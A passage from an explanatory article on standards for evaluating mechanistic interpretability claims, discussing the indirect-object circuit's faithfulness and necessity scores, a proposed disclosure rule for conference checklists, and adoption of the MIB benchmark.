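| A search finds sets of heads whose removal makes the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09 | No example measure covers this | Strong evidence against the first assumption |

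Someone who used only the five dimensions could report the 87% as good evidence of causal validity. Under the disclosure rule, Wang and colleagues would have to look at the third row and explain how their claim changes if the circuit is missing something. They might say that the 26 heads are enough to produce most of the score when the other heads are set to their average values, which is a weaker claim than having found the whole mechanism.

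But the rule sets no minimum score, and the five dimensions reveal a problem that Lin and Liu's three assumptions don't cover. Ablating every MLP after the first lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. That gives those MLPs a necessity score of 1.31, compared with 0.05 for the name movers, yet the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do. The score doesn't show that they do anything specific to indirect objects, since removing so much of the model could damage almost any task. Testing other behaviours, as Barez and colleagues recommend, would help determine whether the effect is specific to this one.

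The BlackboxNLP competition has adopted one of the benchmarks, MIB. The reporting rules have seen less adoption so far. Lin and Liu ask the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their rule to the checklists that authors complete when submitting papers. ICML accepted *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* as a poster in 2026, but that doesn't commit the conference to applying the paper's recommendations. Barez and colleagues describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge.
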